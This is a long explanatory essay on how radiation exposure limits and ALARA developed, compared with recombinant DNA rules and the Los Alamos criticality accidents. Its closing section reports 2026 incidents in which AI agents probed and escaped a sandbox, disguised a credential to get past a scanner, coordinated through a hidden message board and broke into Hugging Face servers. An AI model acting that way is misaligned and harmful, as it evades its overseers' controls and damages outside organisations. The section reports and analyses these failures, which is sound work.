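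In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. People around the world began to worry about fallout, the radioactive dust from nuclear explosions. Almost everybody received some radiation from it, though most received very little. Such small doses would do nothing if all of radiation's effects had a threshold, but if there was no threshold, even a one-in-a-million risk would mean about 2,700 cases among the 2.7 billion people then alive. Muller's question about thresholds had become political. The US National Academy of Sciences adopted the linear no-threshold model in 1956, and the ICRP followed in 1959.

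The ICRP's recommendations of 1958 limited the total dose a worker could have received by a given age:

D = 5 × (N − 18)

Here N is the worker's age in years and D is the dose in rem, an older unit equal to 10 mSv. The formula allowed an average of 50 mSv a year from the age of 18, so a 30-year-old could have received 600 mSv in all. It counted from the start of a career because geneticists cared about the dose people accumulated before they had children. In 1977 the commission replaced the formula with a simple limit of 50 mSv a year.

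Once a limit represented an acceptable risk, regulators needed another risk to compare it with. In its 1991 rules, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian reactors and radioactive materials, set the limit so that a worker's risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would roughly equal the risk of death in industries without radiation.

The comparison depends on how dangerous a given dose is, and by 1990 the estimates had risen sharply. In 1977 the ICRP had put the risk of a fatal cancer at about 1 per cent per sievert (1,000 mSv). Its 1990 figure for workers was 4 per cent. The commission cut the limit to an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with no more than 50 in any one year. The yearly risk for a worker at the limit, before and after, was:

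- 1977: 0.05 sieverts × 1 per cent = 0.05 per cent, or 5 in 10,000.
- 1990: 0.02 sieverts × 4 per cent = 0.08 per cent, or 8 in 10,000.

The ICRP lowered the limit by less than its estimate of the danger had risen, so it accepted a slightly higher estimated risk for workers at the limit than it had in 1977. The NRC cited its regulatory experience and kept the higher limit of 50 mSv, which still applies in the United States.

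### Why the genetic evidence took so long

Genetics had little effect on the limits until the 1950s, although Muller published his results seven years before the first international limit. Ignorance doesn't explain the delay. Between 1903 and 1907, researchers in several countries showed that radiation stunted or deformed the embryos of frogs, chickens and mammals. Yet in 1924 the Swedish radiologist Lars Edling recommended X-rays for diagnosing pregnancy and reported about 270 such examinations.

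Klos and Rentetzi blame the delay on unresolved scientific disputes, cautious institutions and the difficulty of turning genetic theory into binding rules. They also think doctors found it hard to accept that a treatment for cancer could threaten future generations. These explanations are plausible, but the nature of the harm probably mattered too. Radiation burned the hands of colleagues, whereas a mutation might appear in somebody's grandchild, if at all. And while only a few thousand people worked with X-rays, they would have added very few mutations to the population as a whole. Fallout removed that reason for waiting by exposing whole populations.

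The dispute over X-rays in pregnancy shows how long disagreement about data could last. In 1956 the British doctor Alice Stewart reported that children who had died of cancer were more likely than other children to have been exposed to diagnostic X-rays before birth. Her team analysed about a third of an initial 1,416 deaths between 1952 and 1955. They asked the mothers about X-rays, so critics could object that a mother whose child had died might remember an examination that other mothers had forgotten.

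Brian MacMahon avoided this problem in 1962 by using medical records. He studied a population of 734,243 children born in the north-eastern United States and again found a link between X-rays before birth and childhood leukaemia. But in 1970 Seymour Jablon and Hiroo Kato found no increase in cancer among children exposed to the atomic bombs in the womb.

Citing Stewart's biographer, Gayle Greene, Klos and Rentetzi also describe a campaign by the epidemiologist Richard Doll to discredit Stewart. Even if Greene is right, MacMahon's results conflicted with the later bomb-survivor study, so the dispute would have lasted for some time without Doll.

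One account dates the ICRP's first specific recommendations for pregnant women to 1965, although others put the first advice in 1956 or 1957. Some of its evidence of neglect is weak. It cites a 1958 complaint by Karl Morgan, a member of the commission, that it was "a bit ridiculous" to allow the eyes three times as much exposure as the reproductive organs, but this means that the reproductive organs already had the stricter limit.

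Their account also combines two different harms. A mutation in an egg or sperm cell can pass to later generations, whereas radiation in the womb injures one child directly. In 1954, a study of 98 women who had been pregnant during the bombings found small heads and intellectual disability among their children, especially those exposed close to the explosions. This was strong evidence for protecting pregnant women, but not evidence of inherited mutations. Researchers have never demonstrated inherited harm in the children survivors conceived after the bombings. Fear of mutations was a major reason the limit was lowered in 1958, but cancer turned out to be the larger danger to the people the limit protected.

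### From "lowest possible" to "reasonably achievable"

When the ICRP cut the limit in 1950, it also recommended reducing exposure to the "lowest possible level". Taken literally, this would have closed every X-ray department, because the lowest possible exposure is none. By 1959 the wording was "as low as practicable". In 1965 the commission changed it to "as low as is readily achievable", taking economic and social considerations into account. In the 1970s it replaced "readily" with "reasonably", which gave the principle its modern name, ALARA.

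In 1977 the ICRP made it one of three principles:

- **Justification:** an activity that exposes people to radiation should do more good than harm.
- **Optimisation:** the size of doses, the chance of receiving them and the number of people exposed should be as low as reasonably achievable.
- **Limitation:** no individual's dose should exceed the limit, even if the activity is worthwhile for society as a whole.

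A limit alone gives an employer no reason to reduce a worker's dose from 40 mSv to 10, even if it would cost almost nothing. Under the linear model, that reduction removes three quarters of the risk from the dose. ALARA requires the employer to look for such reductions and compare their benefits with their costs.

An employer can make this comparison in dollars. The American Institute of Physics gives $5,200 as an example of what the NRC considers a reasonable cost for avoiding one person-rem, which is one rem received by one person or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten people. Suppose a $20,000 shield would spare each of ten workers 5 mSv, or half a rem. It would save 5 person-rem, worth $26,000, so the employer should buy it. If it spared each of them only 1 mSv, the saving would be worth $5,200 and the employer could reasonably refuse. A 50 mSv limit would not require the shield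 in either case if the workers were already receiving 30 mSv.

ALARA also gives some protection when a limit is set too high. When the ICRP lowered its annual limit from 50 to 20 mSv, a hospital that had kept its staff at 5 mSv already met the new limit, and its staff had been safer under the old one.

### How the system survived limits that were too high

Later committees judged every international limit before 1990 to be too high. Someone exposed to the full 1934 limit for ten years would have received about 5,000 mSv, which by the ICRP's 1990 estimate carries an extra risk of roughly 20 per cent of dying of cancer. Yet hospitals and governments did not conclude that exposure limits were worthless or that they could learn nothing more from the experts.

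One reason is that the experts had presented their limits as open to change. The American committee called its 1936 figure provisional. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, stated in 1957 that its standards could change with new knowledge, and the NRC repeated this in 1991. So when a limit was lowered, employers had already been told to expect changes. Frederick Flinn, by contrast, had denied any hazard in dial painting and later had to retract the claim.

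Numerical limits also made mistakes easier to correct. A committee could tighten a limit by a factor of three, which would have been much harder to do with an instruction to "be careful". Employers who measured exposure to check compliance produced records that researchers could later compare with illness and death. When a committee chose a new number, the instruments and inspectors were already in place.

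None of this helped people who had already received the higher doses, and revision was not automatic. In 2008 the NRC's staff proposed aligning American rules with the ICRP's latest recommendations. In 2012 the commissioners refused to prepare a case for a lower worker limit. When the agency asked for public views on other changes in 2014, it received 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters. Most of the comments opposed the changes, largely because people doubted that the safety benefits justified the cost. The agency dropped the work in 2016 after concluding that the existing rules were adequate.

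### The dispute over the linear no-threshold model

The best evidence for something like a threshold comes from radium. Toohey, in *The Saga of the Radium Dial Painters*, lists bone tumours among 759 measured dial painters by how much radium each had taken in:

| Radium intake (µCi) | People | Bone tumours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 100 | 644 | 0 | 0% |
| 100–249 | 27 | 2 | 7% |
| 250–499 | 32 | 9 | 28% |
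| 500–999 | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| 1,000–2,499 | 22 | 15 | 68% |
| More than 2,500 | 16 | 4 | 25% |

The share probably drops in the last row because some of the most heavily exposed people died of other radiation injuries before a tumour could develop. Apart from the bone tumours, the only excess cancers were in the sinuses and the mastoid, the bone behind the ear. There was no excess of leukaemia.

Finding no tumours in 644 people is far stronger evidence than the seven healthy people of 1941. By the same calculation, the average risk among the 644 could still be as high as about 0.5 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the seven. Whether this rules out a straight-line relation between intake and risk depends on how much radium the 644 had taken in. Among people with 250 to 499 µCi, the risk was about 0.075 per cent per microcurie. If the 644 averaged 10 µCi, a straight line would predict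 about five tumours, and finding none would be very unlikely. At an average of 2 µCi, it would predict only one, so finding none would not be surprising.

Argonne National Laboratory found that the risk rose more like the square or cube of the intake than in a straight line. Robley Evans went further and proposed a "practical threshold" at an average skeletal dose of 10 grays (a unit of absorbed energy). Below that dose, a tumour might take so long to appear that the person would die of something else first. But when Argonne plotted the time each bone tumour took to appear against the person's intake, the results did not support this explanation. The tumours may instead be very rare at low doses.

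The measured painters were also an unusually healthy group, because most had to live long enough to be measured. Leaving aside tumours caused by radium, they had 39 per cent fewer deaths than expected. Another 476 painters, who were never measured, had 76 per cent more than expected. Twenty-seven of the unmeasured painters had radium-induced tumours, but researchers can't place them in the table without knowing their intakes. The government ended the follow-up in 1993, when more than 1,000 people with measured radium were still alive.

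Even if there is a real threshold for radium, that would not show that there is one for X-rays. Radium exposes bone to alpha particles for decades, while X-rays can reach the whole body and cause leukaemia and many common cancers. The main evidence on external radiation still comes from studies of the atomic bomb survivors. Their risk of solid cancers rises roughly in proportion to dose above about 100 mSv, but at lower doses any effect is hard to separate from chance and from ordinary differences between people.

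Harm from low doses is hard to detect mostly because a study would need so many people. About 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. On the ICRP's 1990 estimate, a dose of 10 mSv would raise a worker's risk by 0.04 percentage points. Researchers would need to compare about 16 million exposed people with 16 million otherwise identical unexposed people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase.

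Critics of the linear model argue that regulators should not base rules on a risk this small and uncertain. They point out that cells repair damaged DNA, and that a dose spread over years may do less harm than the same dose received all at once. Some also claim that low doses are beneficial, an idea called hormesis. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon the model, remove ALARA and double the worker limit to 100 mSv. The agency rejected them in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for hormesis and no major scientific advisory body that supported it as a basis for regulation.

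Defenders reply that repair is imperfect and that one damaged cell could in principle start a cancer. A straight line is a cautious assumption when the true shape is unknown, so they don't need to prove that it is exactly right. It is also easy to apply, because doses from different sources and years can be added. The ICRP warned in 1977 that the real risk at low doses might be lower.

A threshold might also be too low to justify the present limits. In E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026), the nuclear engineer Steven Biegalski said there was "really no evidence" of harm at 50 mSv a year for workers or 1 mSv for the public. But the NRC cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 10 mSv. If that is right, a worker who receives the American limit is well above any threshold. The analysis is less of a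 problem for Biegalski's claim about the public limit, and harm at that dose is almost impossible to test for directly.

### The American attempt to remove ALARA

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate radiation limits" instead. According to AIP, the order described the models as lacking a "sound scientific basis". More broadly, the order aimed to speed up reactor licensing and quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Department of Energy, which has its own radiation rules, removed ALARA in January 2026 without directly replacing it.

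The NRC published its proposal on 15 July 2026. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), called it potentially the most significant revision of the agency's radiation standards since 1991. The agency found no scientific basis for a cancer threshold and no alternative model that was ready for use in regulation. It therefore proposed to keep a linear model and the existing dose limits, but to remove ALARA from its rules.

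Employers would follow a "graded approach" instead of ALARA, with stronger precautions required as doses pass fixed levels below the limit. The proposal would also let workers exceed some annual limits if their employer took certain steps and their doses over several years stayed within a larger total. Companies could keep their existing protection programmes.

The NRC objects that ALARA has no clear stopping point. Companies differ widely in what they will pay to avoid a given dose, and they generally pay much more than the agency's own figure. The agency argues that inspectors and companies have come to treat any available dose reduction as necessary, whether or not it is reasonable. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*).

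This is a fair criticism of how people have applied ALARA but a weaker argument for removing it. The graded approach is meant to keep doses from exceeding the limit. Under the linear model, which the NRC has kept, reducing doses further below the limit still prevents some cancers, but employers would no longer have a general duty to make reasonable reductions. The agency could instead have told employers to stop spending on reductions above a fixed cost per person-rem. It considered clarifying ALARA but decided that this would not solve the problem for long.

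The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* also objects that the agency confirmed the science behind the linear model while removing a protection based on it. The practical effect is uncertain. The NRC expects little change at existing large reactors and estimates in its draft analysis that industry would save only about $9.5 million a year, though it could not quantify every cost and benefit. The effect may be larger at new companies, which have no established protection programmes to keep.

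The agency accepted comments until 31 August and expected to finish the rule within months. On 22 October, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) described a different rule, on the use of reactor test data, as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order, so the removal of ALARA was apparently still a proposal then.

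## What determined how long protective rules took

Safety advice for X-ray users appeared within a year of the first X-ray images, while dial painters waited about eleven years for theirs. Once the injuries were recognised, however, dial painters' habits changed much faster than those of X-ray users. X-ray injuries began within months of first use, so one count of years is enough for X-rays in the table.

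| Step | X-rays | Years after first use | Dial painting | Years after first use | Years after first recognised injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | Early 1896 | – | 1913 | – | – |
| First recognised injury | Early 1896 | Under 1 | October 1922 | 9 | – |
| First handling rule | December 1896 | 1 | 1924 | 11 | About 2 |
| Change in common practice | About 1905 | 9 | 1925–26 | 12–13 | 3–4 |
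| Official guidance | 1913 | 17 | 1929 | 16 | 7 |
| Numerical limit | 1934 | 38 | 1941 | 28 | 19 |

Several of these dates are disputable. Argonne National Laboratory reports that George Kunz painted the hands of his own watch with a luminous radium compound in 1903. Von Sochocky began selling radium watches in 1913, and the Orange factory opened in 1917. The first recognised injury came 19 years after Kunz painted his watch and five years after the factory opened. Counting from 1917 is probably fairer, because few people painted dials before the war.

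The date most open to question is the one for X-ray practice, 1905, when gloves and aprons became routine in Britain. Operators kept using the hand test after that, and protection stayed patchy for decades. A later date would increase the contrast with dial painting.

How long official guidance took depends on which bodies count as official. The German Roentgen Society, a professional body, issued an information sheet in 1913. A British code followed in 1921 and an international one in 1928, but British law did not follow until 1961. For dial painting, the US Department of Labor outlined ways to protect workers in 1929, though New Jersey's labour commissioner had already ordered changes at the Orange plant in 1925.

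### Five explanations

Protective rules for dial painting were slow to start because the illness took years to appear. X-ray burns appeared within weeks, but the first dial painters usually fell ill five to ten years after starting work. The woman whose jaw disease a doctor reported in October 1922 had started about five years earlier, roughly when the Orange factory opened, so nobody could have noticed her illness much sooner. Delayed symptoms don't explain why X-ray operators kept putting their hands in the beam for years after they had seen the burns. The cancers came later, but the burns alone were bad enough to justify a change.

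The ability to measure exposure matters mainly for the last row of the table. Both limits had to wait for a reliable way to measure, but the handling rules did not. Martland's electroscope helped show that radium caused the dial painters' illness, but he only had to detect the radium, not measure it accurately.

Experts who burned their own hands published advice faster than employers whose workers fell ill. Thomson could experiment on his own finger and write to a journal, whereas a dial painter with a decaying jaw depended on a dentist to notice a pattern. But the experts were slower to change their habits, because a doctor could decide for himself that an X-ray image was worth the risk, and usually nobody could overrule him. A factory manager could forbid lip-pointing and watch the workers to make sure they complied.

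Who held the evidence also mattered, though less than the story of the Harvard report suggests. US Radium withheld that report for 14 of the 34 months between the first recognised injury and the report's publication. For most of the other 20, state officials had Szamatolski's letter naming radium and did not stop lip-pointing. If the company had published the report at once, lip-pointing might have ended about a year earlier. Reports of X-ray burns were public in journals from 1896, but practice still took about nine years to change.

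The remaining explanation is cost. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* points out that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer and come later. A lead-lined box cost money, and an operator who stopped testing the tube on his own hand needed another way to judge it. Protection was simpler for dial painters, who could shape their brushes with a cloth instead of their lips.

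Lambert notes that the painters could work faster and earn more by using their lips, so switching to the cloth could cut their wages even though it cost the employer almost nothing. This may be why the Radium Dial Company found it so hard to stop the practice. Cost also does not explain why X-ray users ignored the advice to stand further from the tube, since following it cost very little.

These explanations come partly from the two histories they are supposed to explain, so it is unsurprising that each fits some of the evidence. A harder test is to apply them to two other cases, one in which scientists wrote rules before anybody was hurt and one in which physicists continued a dangerous practice after it had killed a colleague.

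### Recombinant DNA: rules before any known injury

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make it and put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Some worried that a bacterium carrying a dangerous gene might escape from a laboratory and spread. The biologist Sydney Brenner warned that accidents in this field, unlike car accidents, would be "self-replicating and could also be contagious".

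In 1974 scientists working on recombinant DNA called for a voluntary pause in some of the experiments. Matthew Cobb (2025) recounts in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that about 140 academic researchers, along with journalists and company scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference grounds in California to work out how to resume safely. They agreed on an outline of safety rules, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, issued guidelines in 1976.

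The main idea of the Asilomar statement was to match the handling rules to an experiment's estimated danger. A low-risk experiment needed only good laboratory practice, while a riskier one needed a more secure laboratory, weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside it, or both. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025) credits the statement with influencing the biosafety levels that laboratories around the world still use.

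Researchers had been doing recombinant DNA experiments for only two or three years when they met at Asilomar. Official guidance came about four years after first use, compared with 16 or 17 years for dial painting and X-rays. Nobody was known to have been hurt. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages from the late 1970s, as the harms people had feared did not appear.

Some scientists thought from the start that the rules were needlessly strict. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, called out at the meeting that nobody could measure the risks. He thought there was no danger and that researchers should get on with their work. Another participant said he had swallowed his engineered microbe without ill effects, but this was weak evidence, much like that of the dial-painting instructors who swallowed radium paint.

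In their anniversary editorial, *Innovation and biotechnology*, Stuart Smyth and Matthew Pavlovich argue that the guidelines rested on the most accurate science then available, because the meeting brought together the people who had done the experiments. That is a good answer to the charge that the scientists were careless or hysterical. Relaxing the rules later doesn't show that the scientists were wrong to begin strictly, because in 1975 they had no good way to tell the safe experiments from the dangerous ones. But we can't conclude from the absence of accidents that the rules prevented any, because the experiments may have been safe all along. In that case, the rules mainly delayed research.

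Other critics thought the meeting was too narrow. The molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained the same year that the participants had not explicitly considered the wider social and ethical implications, including the eventual genetic engineering of humans (quoted in Inf'OGM, 2025). The historian Charles Weiner wrote that the meeting had dealt with "the means, not the ends" (cited by the campaign group GMWatch, 2025).

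Cobb adds two subjects that the participants did not discuss but that later proved important. One was biological weapons, which a recent treaty had apparently dealt with, although the Soviet Union had begun a secret weapons programme that involved members of its delegation. The other was patents. A few weeks before the meeting, Paul Berg, one of the organisers, was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought to patent a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich. *Taking responsibility*, an essay on the meeting's legacy, argues more broadly that such self-regulation preserved scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually led to distrust.

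The best reply is that the participants could settle a narrow question. Cobb notes that the 1975 meeting had a single limited aim, which a vote could achieve. The anniversary meeting in February 2025 was much broader, with 300 people from six continents, and it reached no single conclusion. Its participants produced 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only 10 per cent of attendees, or about 30 people. One condemned biological weapons. Others proposed ways to assess the risks of releasing engineered organisms and to govern artificial intelligence in biotechnology. Two set out the arguments on each side of using genetic engineering in conservation.

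The 2025 meeting did not decide whether the 1975 rules had been too strict, but it suggests that a wider agenda in 1975 would have slowed agreement. That is a reasonable defence for leaving human genetic engineering out of a discussion of laboratory safety, but a poor one for leaving out the patents, since the public needed to know whether the people writing the rules stood to profit from them.

According to Cobb, the scientists also accepted rules because they feared that the federal government would otherwise impose harsher ones. The pause probably helped too, because researchers who wanted to resume their experiments had to agree on rules first.

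### Los Alamos: a danger everyone understood

A mass of plutonium becomes critical when the neutrons from each splitting atom cause, on average, one more atom to split, so that the chain reaction sustains itself. During and after the war, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico tested how close a bomb core was to this point. They added or moved pieces of material around the core by hand to reflect escaping neutrons back into it, while watching radiation counters. If a piece went too close, the core could release a lethal burst of radiation in a fraction of a second.

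On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2 kg plutonium core with only a security guard present. He dropped a brick, and the core briefly went critical. He took the stack apart by hand and died nearly a month later.

The laboratory changed little in response. Malenfant (1996), in *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents*, notes one new procedure, a ban on doing hazardous experiments alone. Paxton (1978), in *Thirty Years at Pajarito Canyon Site*, records that the work moved to a more remote site in April 1946, but that staff still assembled urgently needed configurations by hand. The physicists knew the work was dangerous. Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, told Louis Slotin, the head of the group, that he would be "dead within a year" if he carried on as he was.

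On 21 May 1946 Slotin's colleague Alvin Graves, who was going to do some of the experiments while Slotin was away, asked him for a demonstration. Slotin first said he didn't have the right materials, then remembered there were plutonium cores in the room and offered to do it "in about two minutes". Raemer Schreiber, who was working at another bench, joked that he would leave if it took two minutes but stay if it took half an hour.

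Slotin used the same core that had killed Daghlian, this time between two beryllium shells. He held up one side of the upper shell with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, the shells closed, and Schreiber saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. Slotin threw off the upper shell within a few tenths of a second, but he died nine days later.

The witnesses and later writers disagree about the precautions Slotin took, but whichever account is right, the safety of everyone in the room depended on his grip. APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) reports that he liked to remove the spacers that kept the shells apart and rely on the screwdriver alone. In the security guard's account, which appears in the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*, the screwdriver slipped while Slotin was taking a spacer out. Schreiber wrote a week after the accident that Slotin had provided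 wedges but that they had failed. Schreiber had been concentrating on his own work, so the guard's version is at least as credible.

In a letter to a friend, the physicist Philip Morrison called Slotin's work "the usual hasty and not-much planned experiment." He estimated Slotin's average dose at about 800 roentgens, give or take 200, which is roughly 8,000 times the Manhattan Project's daily limit of 0.1 roentgens. An exposure limit can control how much radiation people receive in routine work, but it can't keep two pieces of metal apart during an experiment like Slotin's.

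### What changed after Slotin

The laboratory's deputy director suspended all manual assembly. Less than a year later, by April 1947, a remote-controlled replacement was working, with the operators a quarter of a mile from the plutonium. According to Paxton, management had to approve detailed procedures for every experiment. One person monitored safety, and any crew member could stop the work. The designers relied on gravity to pull the material apart if something failed.

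Schreiber, who took over the group that September, had doubted that new rules would be enough. He wrote that Slotin had nominally complied with the existing ones, and that the people in the room had agreed to the procedure by their silence. He wanted every new experiment to have an observer whose job was to stop anything dangerous. He also proposed that anyone no longer nervous about the work should move to another job.

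The remote controls protected operators, who still made mistakes but no longer stood next to the plutonium. Paxton counted eight occasions by 1978 on which equipment at the site had produced a larger reaction than the operators intended. This is better evidence that distance protects people than that training or written procedures do.

Most of the five explanations predict that the physicists would have changed their methods after Daghlian's death. The injury was immediate, they had good instruments, they were experts risking their own lives, and they held the evidence themselves. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971) later attributed both accidents to stacking the reflector by hand.

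The time and effort that protection required explain part of the delay. In The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016), the historian Alex Wellerstein argues that people had put speed before safety during the war, and that physicists could quickly alter an assembly they had built by hand. A remote laboratory took months to build. But the war had been over for nearly nine months when Slotin died. The group was preparing for bomb tests in the Pacific, which may have kept up the pressure, but the demonstration was not urgent, and using the spacers would have taken no extra time or money.

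Familiarity better explains Slotin's use of a screwdriver. He had done such experiments before without harm, and his colleagues trusted his judgement. The hand test injured X-ray operators slowly, while Slotin was injured all at once, but in both cases skilled people had learned from experience to treat a dangerous habit as safe.

### What survives the comparison

| | X-rays | Dial painting | Recombinant DNA | Los Alamos |
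|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before injury appeared | Weeks for burns | Usually 5–10 years | No known injury | Days at most |
| Reliable measurement of exposure when rules began | No | No | No | Yes |
| People at risk | Experts, their staff and patients | Employees | Researchers and possibly the public | Experts |
| Who held the evidence | Readers of the journals | The company, for 14 months | The researchers | The laboratory |
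| Cost of safer practice | Moderate | Low for the employer | Delayed research | High for remote control; none for spacers |
| Time to a change in practice | About 9 years after the first injuries | 3–4 years after the first recognised injury | Pause before any injury | 9 months after the first accident |

Latency still explains how long a harm goes unnoticed, but it does not set a minimum time for writing rules, since the biologists acted on a harm they could only imagine. They could describe in advance how it might happen, which would have been hard for the painters who licked their brushes in 1917.

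Measurement helps explain when exposure limits arrived, but not when handling rules did. Biologists followed handling rules for half a century without measuring the risks. At the 2025 meeting, they spent several hours on how to measure the environmental risks of engineered organisms, and learned that the US Environmental Protection Agency had no framework for doing so.

Experts did not reliably protect themselves faster than employers protected workers, and the distinction only helps explain who noticed an injury first. Control of the evidence probably delayed protection for the dial painters by about a year. Cost explains the timing better, since cheap changes often came sooner, but biologists accepted an expensive pause in their work, and Slotin worked without spacers even though they were free.

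Practice may also change quickly when a few people can require it. One official could stop hand assembly at Los Alamos, and the NIH could attach conditions to its grants. Dial painting had only a few dozen important employers. X-ray work was spread across many hospitals and private practices, and nobody was in charge of them all. This explanation fits the order of events in all four cases, but it was devised after looking at them, so the fit is weak evidence. Officials at Los Alamos also had the same authority after Daghlian's death and made little use of it.

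Four cases can't separate this many causes. Even if each of the original five explanations were a yes-or-no condition, there would be 32 combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. The cases also aren't independent. The Manhattan Project's leaders knew about the dial painters, so their early attention to routine exposure resulted partly from that earlier failure.

### The hazards people forget

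A collection of famous disasters also makes early warnings look more reliable than they were at the time. People write histories of X-ray burns and radium poisoning because the harm was real. If workers in 1900 took elaborate precautions against something harmless, few historians would study them.

Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examined 88 cases that critics had described as regulation of a risk that did not exist. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists could later say with at least 67 per cent confidence that the suspected risk was absent. Only four qualified: the American swine flu scare of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain.

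Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that people wrongly ignored, and that fear of false alarms should not prevent precaution. Their study is good evidence that critics exaggerate the number of false alarms, but weaker evidence about how common they are. If every uncertain case proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 33. They also excluded alarms that led to no regulation, such as the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer. Excluding them makes sense for judging governments, but X-ray users and biologists first changed their behaviour without a government order, and people can do the same in response to a false alarm.

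An unnecessary precaution can do serious harm, as the swine flu response did when it led to some deaths. Most are probably more like the Vaseline that Fuchs recommended in 1896. It cost little and did nothing, and people remember it only because the rays were dangerous.

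## What went wrong in the internal use of AI models in 2026

In 2026 several leading AI developers discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during internal tests. Most of these tests measured how well a model could hack, and the developers had meant to keep them away from real targets.

### How internal use can cause harm

The break-ins are examples of a model acting beyond its permission. Anthropic described this danger in an April 2026 risk assessment focused on Claude Mythos Preview. It feared that a model with extensive access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Models did tamper with their developers' systems and test records in 2026, but in the cases investigators examined, the models seemed to be trying to complete a task, not to prepare some later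 harm.

Misuse by an employee, or by a thief who steals a model, was still only a prediction and played no part in the incidents below. But the incidents gave more reason to worry about it. OpenAI's agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack, and a person who controlled the same agents could choose the target.

Internal models may also speed up AI research that outsiders cannot see. There is some evidence of the speed-up, but its possible harms are still only predictions. One of the clearest examples became public only because a model disobeyed its instructions.

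### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Staff then had it work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significantly better training method.

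OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The contest's instructions were to submit them on the public website GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It was working in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to block access to GitHub. The model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and submitted its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

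In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a login credential and openly stated that it was doing so to get round the scanner. OpenAI's controls checked one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable by itself.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. It then restored limited access. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the company had designed the safeguards around failures it already knew about.

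Earlier models had stopped when they met such restrictions. This may be weak evidence that they were willing to obey, since OpenAI also reported that they were less persistent and had not found a way out. A developer who sees only that a model has never broken a rule cannot easily tell whether it is unwilling or unable to break one.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026. The same day, its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

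### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The intrusion grew out of a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking, to measure the agents' full hacking ability. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package server that was connected to the internet.

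In August, OpenAI reconstructed the events for a technical report and found that agents had begun to misuse that server during training. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on documents it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the server and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found the notes and added their own, until the server became a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately. OpenAI had given them all the same login, so they could do this without breaking in. By 26 May, some agents had used the server to reach the internet.

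OpenAI had several chances to notice:

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the board was |
| 27 June | A security tool reported agents scanning the research network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
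| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents knocked out the package server, and responders found that the agents had gained administrator control | Staff rebuilt the server and blocked the known weakness; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity on OpenAI's network | Staff investigated, began stopping the tests, and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

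The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, within about a day of the restart, and had set up a new message board by that evening. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials already exposed online and posted them for the others. The next day, the agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut off access on 13 July.

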